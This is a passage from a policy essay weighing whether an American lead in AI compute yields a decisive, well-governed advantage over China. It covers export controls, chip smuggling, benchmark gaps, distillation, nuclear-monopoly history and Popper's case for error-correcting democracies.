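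Rules also affect how fast data centers get built. Texas lets new power plants connect before the transmission lines are fully upgraded and makes them cut output when the lines are overloaded. Connecting takes two to three years there, compared with five to seven in most of the country. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first permit for gas turbines took two weeks. A democracy can therefore choose to build quickly without giving officials the powers Emirati officials have, though faster reviews may miss environmental damage. Elon Musk's xAI got one of its data centers running quickly in part by operating gas turbines before it had formal air permits.

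### American data centers in the Gulf

American companies are building in the Gulf because it offers speed, land and capital. Amazon has data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and OpenAI has its Stargate UAE project. A count by location would assign this compute to authoritarian states, though American companies may own much of it.

The host government and the United States also share control of a site. The host can tax and inspect it, require local partners and cut the power, but the models there need regular updates from the American developer, and Washington can withhold replacement chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host to an oil exporter: even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give it leverage if it could credibly threaten to shut that compute off. They would still build in the Gulf, but less than a market driven only by speed would, because they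 worry about the region's ties to China and its governments' interest in surveillance.

The war with Iran showed that data centers in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of cover.

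The 22-month figure predates all this, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran two more scenarios. The short-war scenario assumes a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and annual insurance costs of 0.5 percent of the investment, which put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. The long-war scenario doubles all three figures, and the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. Good data on the war's effects is scarce, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts. Epoch AI judged in an April newsletter that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the sea, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

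Even in peacetime, the Gulf has too little electricity to host most of the world's AI. The Gulf countries together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that "the need is not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout" but for a relative shift toward the democratic world. That is a more careful goal than Fluidstack's, but the domestic policies they propose, such as faster permits and shorter grid queues, all speed up construction. Whether that causes a general acceleration depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, building faster in Germany draws in chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and democracies gain a larger share only if those chips would have gone to Abu Dhabi, for example, rather than Texas. If power is scarce, as Microsoft's chief executive says it is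 for his company, faster grid connections bring more chips into use and the whole buildout speeds up.

### Why China is short of chips

China isn't among the model's ten countries, so the model can't show whether democracies build faster than their main rival. Even if they do, their speed might not matter much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves say that China has more than enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make. In 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States.

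Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives construction dates for one big Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later with 42 megawatts of computing equipment. The site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026, after 34 months. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first phase running about 16 months after construction began and had passed 200 megawatts by December 2025. These dates show no sign of the overwhelming Chinese building speed that Aschenbrenner feared, though one site can't represent the whole country, and Huawei had little reason to rush a building it couldn't fill.

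Horinger also shows why megawatts are a poor measure of the competition. Its 170 megawatts support 81,000 H100-equivalents, about half as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China can use more electricity to make up for weaker chips, but it still has to manufacture more of them.

China has trouble producing AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double the 2025 number, but the chips are weak and together will match only 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100s, more than the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimate's range. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and only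 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, sounds much more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of them to Huawei, they would yield tens of millions of pieces of AI silicon a year.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a finished AI chip needs memory as well as silicon. Epoch AI thinks memory is Huawei's main constraint. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower substitute, and another third will depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. The stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as China made that year, its output would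 reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would change these forecasts far more than another gigawatt of data center capacity in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

### How export controls work and where they leak

American policy causes some of this shortage. Since 2022, companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced chips to China, and for years the department's default was to refuse. The department also restricts China's access to the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Without the best of these machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

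The export rule on chips depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is located. Smugglers get around this with front companies that hide the real customer. In one American case described by Fortune (2026), a marketing executive allegedly drafted a message seeking partners who could find Chinese buyers or customers willing to act as a front. His business partner allegedly told him 28 minutes later to delete any mention of China.

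Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. Using indictments, news reports and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, but it counted only those whose paperwork named the chips. Smuggling therefore adds substantially to China's total but does little to reduce America's lead, since even the highest estimate is small compared with what one large American company owns.

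The controls did not cover renting chips abroad, which is probably the bigger gap. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. An export lawyer it interviewed thinks the training may have happened outside China.

In November, the administration did by regulation much of what the House's remote-use bill would have done. BIS (2026), whose announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips, said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), advanced chips need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or with Chinese parents.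 They also need one for delivery to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying American company. The rule also restores license requirements for several older groups of countries, which have included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Washington can still restrict the supply of chips to the Gulf.

The rule took effect on November 19, although the part on data centers has another 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Its effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and whether they can find out who is using a rented server. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Not all of the lost customers would have served China. But at roughly $40,000 each, even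 the lower figure would buy about a million of Nvidia's leading chips, with more computing power than everything Huawei makes in 2026. If a large part of that demand was Chinese, China has been using far more compute than its 5 or 10 percent share suggests.

Washington had meanwhile been easing its limits on direct chip sales to China. In January it began reviewing license applications case by case for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collected a 25 percent tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that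 shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

By then the Chinese government was already turning most of the chips away. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even though they are desperate for compute. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the compute held back was equal to roughly two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Letting those H200s in would raise the compute inside China by perhaps a fifth. Unlimited sales would add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

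## Testing whether more compute brings a lead, and a lead brings power

China has far less compute than the United States, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Step 2 of the argument, that more compute gives a lead in AI, has so far held only in a weak form. For step 3 to hold, a lead of months must be enough to bring power over rivals.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

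Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between the two groups is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models from different years on one scale, an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on November 4. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. This lag grows by a day every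 day until the next release, so the date of measurement can easily change the result by a month.

It also describes only the past. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot was 31 points behind, and nobody knows how long it will need to reach that score.

The gap is wider in computer security. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's scores on an index that combines many tests of hacking skill. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, so Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The leaders had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

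In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the length of the task. On 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws and taking programs apart, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but a larger gap on long tasks would not be surprising, since a model can answer short questions well and still fail to follow a long plan.

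The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up. It warned that open-weight models might not match the jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Six months later, GLM-5.3 was close to that level but still below both models.

A model with a high general score can still have a serious weakness. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot claimed in July that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was comparable to the best American models. By Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind. It did much worse when American and British government testers examined its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,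 study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

Public tests probably understate how far the followers are behind, because developers can train on similar questions, whether they mean to or not. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The gap may also be larger on real work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work this autumn, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis.

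Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The longest tasks that closed models can finish have been doubling in length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open-weight models, the length has been doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year, but two fitted trends are weak evidence for such a forecast, and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

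| What the test covers | Date | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, latest Chinese model | December 2026 | 3 months (2 at release) | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, short tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, long simulated attack | July 2026 | almost 7 months | AISI |
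| Hacking, combined index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

None of these rows includes models that labs keep private. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google, for example, gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public got it, and had presumably been testing it for some time before that. If an American lab waits four months to release a finished model and a Chinese lab waits one, a three-month American lead in public releases corresponds to a real lead of six months (3 + 4 − 1). Anthropic says that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed, so a comparison that relies on open-weight models can also overstate the American lead.

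The lead in model capability is probably three to seven months on most public tests, and perhaps longer for difficult work and for unreleased models.

### Why the gap isn't larger

If a model's ability depended only on compute, China would be much further behind. With new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need two and a half years to reach the leader's present amount, because 2.5 to the power of 2.5 is about 10. We would expect a lab with 80 percent of the leader's compute to be three months behind, and a lab with 60 percent to be seven months behind.

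National totals somewhat exaggerate the difference in compute, since the contest is between individual labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and all the compute inside China came to roughly 2 million. Several Chinese labs shared that compute with everyone else in the country, so none of them is likely to have had even 60 percent as much as OpenAI unless it rented a great deal abroad.

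Some of them did rent abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, on American chips that they could not legally import. Followers also need fewer experiments, because once the leader has found what works through trial and error, they can go straight to it. Methods spread when researchers publish them or change employers. The leader also has to use much of its compute to serve customers.

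Owning a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed models when it came out on December 1. Amazon may have used only a little of its compute on Ergo. Because companies can choose how much compute to use on a model, a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its models are.

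### What distillation can copy

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to predict them one fragment at a time, as it would with any other text. The answers are more useful than ordinary text because they contain worked solutions. A model trained by reward has to attempt a hard problem many times before it finds an approach that succeeds, while a model trained by distillation can start from that approach.

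Distillation takes little computation. At six operations per parameter per fragment, training a model with one trillion parameters on ten billion fragments of another model's answers takes 6 × 10²² operations. Training the same model from scratch on twenty trillion fragments takes 2,000 times as many. But the copying lab can't skip the full training run, because it needs a capable model to start with. Anthropic agrees that labs need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, and argues that tighter export controls would therefore make distillation harder too.

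Distillation also makes the follower depend on what the leader releases. Other labs cannot distill a model that only its developer can use, and a lab that relied entirely on copying would have little chance of getting ahead. American developers can therefore widen the gap without building a new data center, either by holding models back or by catching fraudulent accounts.

It is unclear how many months the practice saves. Anthropic calls it systematic industrial espionage, but Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. However, a former ByteDance researcher also said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. That is good evidence that they distill, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be if they stopped.

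### Whether a lead in compute compounds

Anthropic's reply to all this is that a lead in compute will compound into a lead in methods once AI does the research. A toy model shows that this depends on how quickly rivals can copy those methods. The model assumes that AI does all the research, and that ten times the compute makes research only three times as fast (the three is a guess), because many of the experiments duplicate one another. If two labs start level and one has ten times the compute, after a year the smaller lab is behind by two years of work at its own pace. But if the smaller lab can copy each advance six months after the larger lab makes it, it will never be more than six calendar months behind, however fast the larger lab goes.

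So the disagreement about compounding is largely about copying. Even if copying keeps rivals only six months behind, the leader benefits from the speed-up, because a six-month lead then represents more progress.

The record so far shows little sign that leads compound. In Raschka's series, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leading closed models on its release in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this July and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Epoch AI's average lag has grown only from three months to four. According to a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those subsequent cycles have only just begun, but no developer has yet built a lead that large.

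Compounding may still lie ahead. In Epoch AI's trial on its own work, no model could reliably meet the organization's standards, and the models were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which are a large part of research. If AI can't yet do those things well, the effect Anthropic predicts would hardly show in this year's figures. Compounding can also happen more slowly, through money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of ability. A lab with more paying users can buy more chips and may be able to train directly on what those users do.

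One test of the two views has already started. American officials have tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, and a crackdown on distillation is under way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. If the lag rises to nine months and stays there, the shortcuts had been cutting it by several months and compounding had little effect. If it keeps growing after the labs have adjusted, to 12 months and then 18, Anthropic is probably right. Because both shortcuts are closing at the same time, a longer lag would not show which of them mattered more. Separating their effects would require knowing how much compute went into each Chinese model and how much of its training data came from American models. Results on private tests, and the dates when labs on both sides first reached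 each score internally, would also help. Developers have this information but publish very little of it.

SemiAnalysis warns that such results can mislead. As models approach the top score on an old test, the leader has little room to improve and the follower seems to catch up. SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras, each with its own tests. In the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5. Each era begins with a new gap, so a small gap on old tests is weak evidence that the lead has gone.

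### What a few months would be worth

Step 3 holds only if these few months become a decisive advantage, and its supporters rely on recursive self-improvement to widen the gap. In this view, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI might even relieve shortages of compute and energy by designing more efficient chips.

Today's lead is far too short for Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times its ordinary pace. For a seven-month lead, it would have to run at 34 times that pace. Aschenbrenner expects a factor of ten or more.

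The advantage would also be temporary, because a rival three months behind on the same path will have the same systems three months later. The leader would have to design, build and deploy its weapons and extract concessions in that time, unless compounding had lengthened the lag. A decisive advantage therefore depends on compounding, the part of step 2 with the least evidence.

### Countermeasures, theft and factories

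A leader that wants to impose terms on China has to deal with China's nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could prevent others from disarming them by taking countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a country that fears better sensors could build decoys or move its launchers more often.

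The defender has the easier task, because only a few of its weapons need to survive. If a country has 300 launchers and an attacker can destroy each with 99 percent reliability, three launchers survive on average, and the attacker has only a 5 percent chance of destroying all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent reliability the chance rises to 74 percent, which still leaves about one chance in four of losing one or more cities. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the command system could disable all the launchers together, so hacking is a more plausible way than drone swarms to disarm a nuclear power. But the attacker could not rehearse such an attack on the real system without risking discovery.

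Theft could end the advantage sooner. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send abroad in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the owner's compute could run only a tenth as many copies. The American lead in compute would therefore matter even if the lead in models had vanished.

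Most weapons also have to be built in factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, points out that a better test score does not produce drones. Somebody has to find the minerals, make the parts, generate the electricity, train the crews and move everything to the war. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build the factories, but the value of a short lead would still depend on how fast robot industry grows. With a three-month lead, the leader's output would be 19 percent higher than its rival's if industry doubles every year, and eight times its rival's if industry doubles every month, a rate nobody has seen in a sizable industry.

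Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that people and institutions, more than the technology, will determine how quickly AI affects the world. Armies have to rewrite their doctrine, and ministries have to change how they buy things. If this takes years, a rival three to seven months behind will have an equally good model long before either country has reorganized around it, and the advantage will go to whoever reorganizes first. Anthropic partly accepts this when it warns that China could win with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. The argument is weakest for hacking, since software can attack other software without waiting for a new doctrine or factory.

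### A lead in what?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that people talk about "the lead" as if it were one thing. Different countries may lead in cyber offense, cyber defense, robotics, manufacturing, scientific discovery or the use of AI in institutions. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a test, whether it is big enough to overcome the other side's countermeasures, whether the country that holds it can deploy it at scale and how long it will last.

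The American lead in hacking this spring does fairly well by these standards. It worked outside the laboratory, since the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix an unusual number of bugs. It also lasted at least six months, as GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up by October. But it gave the United States no power to dictate anything to China, and it has already lost part of its defensive value. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model found the flaws by analyzing repairs that the developers had written but that had not yet reached users. A model six months behind the best can therefore still break into a browser whose users are waiting for an update, so the lead protected people only to the extent that they got the repairs in time.

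Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the strong version of step 3. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and nuclear weapons irrelevant, it's hard to see why we should assume the United States would still control it. A weaker AI would be easier to control, but factories and alliances would still matter.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American atomic monopoly is one clear historical case of a country holding a revolutionary weapon alone. It lasted four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, far longer than any current lead in AI models.

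The United States gained some advantages from its nuclear monopoly. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, although historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The monopoly may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe after American troops went home, though nobody can show that Stalin was planning one.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not let the United States set terms. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. This was close to the bargain that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. The Soviet Union refused and went on building its own bomb. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain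 as a warning, but the city held out because planes flew in food and coal for almost a year.

One reason was that the United States produced bombs slowly. It had about nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, and very few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

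Espionage shortened the lead as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The Americans didn't know how little time they had. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. A government that plans to use part of its lead to work on safety, or to open negotiations once victory is certain, would need a much better estimate.

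Aschenbrenner prefers a later precedent, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and it led many others to remain without them. An AI treaty on that model might restrain countries that start late, which would not include China.

The comparison fails in several ways, some of which favor step 3. Atomic bombs did not design better atomic bombs, so the American lead did not tend to compound. They were also useful only for mass destruction, so threats to use them over Berlin or Prague were hard to believe. AI could help its owner spy, sabotage and make money without killing anyone, and whoever is ahead might use it much more freely. We also can't infer from American restraint what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly. Anyone who fears a Chinese lead can fairly object that this history covers only how one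 democracy behaved.

Other differences count against step 3. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas China now has hundreds. The United States also had a monopoly on them, while today's leading AI developers sell access to their models, and their rivals publish models nearly as good for anyone to download.

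## What error-correcting institutions can and cannot correct

A decisive advantage would do little for human freedom if the country holding it could not notice and undo its own mistakes. Step 4 of the argument assumes that a democracy can, because it has elections, courts and a free press. These institutions have a fairly good record of correcting errors that people can see and survive. Superintelligence could produce errors that are hidden or fatal, and the faster it arrives, the less these institutions could do about them.

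### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The idea comes from Karl Popper, who in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. The question invites answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", but nobody can count on getting such rulers. Popper asked instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage.

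Popper defines a democracy as a government that the ruled can dismiss without bloodshed, for example by a general election. A tyranny is one they can remove only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. The definition does not require the majority to be right, and in a 1988 essay for The Economist, republished as *From the archives*, Popper declined to say that it is even usually right.

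*Democracy is not a truth machine* attacks the belief that free debate makes democracy a way of finding the truth, and calls its foundations "embarrassing misconceptions". Popper avoids this common objection because he needs voters only to recognize that a government has failed, and he thinks that people who have lived under it are at least somewhat qualified to judge. But they judge afterward, so they have to survive the failure and still be able to vote.

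Popper criticized Plato for asking who should rule instead of how to remove bad rulers. Fluidstack's claim about which ideology will endure is open to the same criticism, because it addresses who should hold superintelligence but not how anyone would take it away from a holder who misused it.

Popper would accept a bad policy in a democracy rather than submit to a wise and benevolent tyrant, as long as people can still work for peaceful change. If a democratic government makes an irreversible mistake with superintelligence, his reason for preferring its mistake to a tyrant's largely disappears.

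Popper also writes that no political power has ever been unchecked, because even the most powerful tyrant depends on helpers and has to make concessions to them. He limits this claim to a world in which one man can't gather enough physical power to dominate all the others. That condition could stop holding if AI replaced the helpers who enforce a tyrant's orders, as Amodei fears.

### Small steps and fast mistakes

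Popper applies the same thinking to policies. He contrasts "Utopian engineering", which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal engineering", which changes one institution at a time. A new kind of health insurance or a penal reform may fail, but the damage is limited and the next government can adjust the policy. A leader who rebuilds everything at once has to ignore many complaints, and will suppress reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. Powerful interests also come to depend on the plan's success, which makes its failure harder to admit.

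Popper answers the objection that engineers design entire factories at once by saying they can do so because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. Few manufacturers, he says, would put a new engine into production from a blueprint without first building a model. Engineers have years of experience with today's AI systems but none with one far more capable than themselves.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from watching officials at work. His 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* describes how they compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, try one and expect to revise it. A small step is easier to predict, because it resembles earlier steps, and easier to undo. Lindblom thought the textbook method, in which officials settle their goals, list every option and work out all the consequences, was impossible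 for any complicated problem, because people know too little and disagree about the goals.

More than half a century later, the political economist Jonathan Bendor found in *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing* that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well, but that the case for his alternative was more mixed. One problem is that small steps can add up to an outcome nobody chose. The economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains after travelers chose, one trip at a time, to drive or fly. A government that hands its work to AI one task at a time could similarly end up with no staff who can still do it.

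The physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's idea to knowledge in general. In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), he argues that any belief may be mistaken, however certain it seems, and that progress comes from finding and removing errors. On this view, democracy, like science, is a tradition of criticism, and it improves its own rules in the same way, as when it extended the vote or abolished slavery.

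Deutsch doesn't object to speed. He quotes the physicist John Wheeler, who wanted "to make the mistakes as fast as possible". But he points out that a mistake in a military or surgical operation can kill, so people should make their mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever they can. Defenders of the race would welcome the exception he allows, which is that nobody can stick to theory when an enemy is about to attack.

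### Four conditions

Popper, Lindblom and Deutsch don't set out a checklist, but their arguments imply four conditions for correcting an error:

1. Someone can see the error.
2. Whoever sees it is free to report it.
3. Someone has the power to reverse it.
4. There is time to do all this before the harm becomes permanent.

An institution can correct an error only if people can detect it, report it and reverse it before the harm becomes permanent. Democracies have a clear advantage over dictatorships in reporting errors, through a free press, and in reversing them, through courts and elections. They have no such advantage in detecting a hidden fault in a machine, and an election cannot undo permanent harm. So a democracy may handle an error no better than a dictatorship would if nobody can see it or if it does its damage at once.

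### Famine, growth and the deaths of leaders

The best-known evidence that democracies correct errors comes from famines. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed between two and three million people. India became independent four years later and has had no comparable famine since, despite severe crop failures. During a drought in 1973, the state of Maharashtra created about five million temporary jobs so that people could afford food. Sen's explanation is that newspapers report hunger early and ministers who ignore it lose elections.

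China had neither check during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivize farming and industrialize rapidly. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. According to Sen, the government believed at the height of the famine that it had 100 million tons more grain than it did. About 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961, while the policies that caused the famine stayed largely in place.

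Sen's claim is a historical observation rather than a statistical test, and it depends heavily on what counts as a "functioning" democracy. Malawi had an elected government when people starved there in 2002. Sen and Jean Drèze added a more important qualification in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). India's higher death rate in ordinary years meant about 3.9 million more deaths annually than it would have had at China's rate. Every eight years, India therefore lost more people to everyday deprivation than China had lost in its famine. The same newspapers and elections that prevented famine did much less about chronic hunger, which is slow, familiar and rarely news.

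Studies of economic growth use better methods but measure something less relevant. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during economic crises, so simply comparing growth before and after a country becomes democratic would wrongly credit democracy with the recovery. They therefore controlled for each country's income over the preceding four years. They also used changes in neighboring countries to help predict a change at home, since democracy spreads in regional waves. Both methods suggest that becoming a democracy eventually raises income per person by about 20 percent, equivalent to an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year over 25 years.

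The margin of error on the main estimate runs from roughly 7 to 35 percent, and regional waves might affect growth in other ways, such as through trade. The gain also seems to come from more investment, more schooling and better health, which needn't involve correcting mistakes. The data probably understate the benefit of replacing dictators, because autocracies seem to exaggerate their growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night and found that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7. Dictators who exaggerate growth also distort the figures their own officials need to notice a failing policy.

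Popper's central claim, that institutions limit the damage bad rulers can do, has had a more direct test. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so a sudden change in growth afterward suggests that the leader mattered. The study found such changes after the deaths of autocrats, with growth rising in some countries and falling in others, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. This is good evidence that democracies depend less on who is in charge. But it concerns presidents and prime ministers, and the public does not elect the heads of AI companies.

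### Slow democracies and quick dictatorships

Democracies can take decades to correct an error that somebody has pointed out clearly. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public. He was free to speak, but the companies that made and sold the additive knew the most about the hazard, and for the next forty years they paid for most of the research on its safety. American regulators began to restrict it only in the 1970s, and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. By then lead had permanently damaged the brains of many children.

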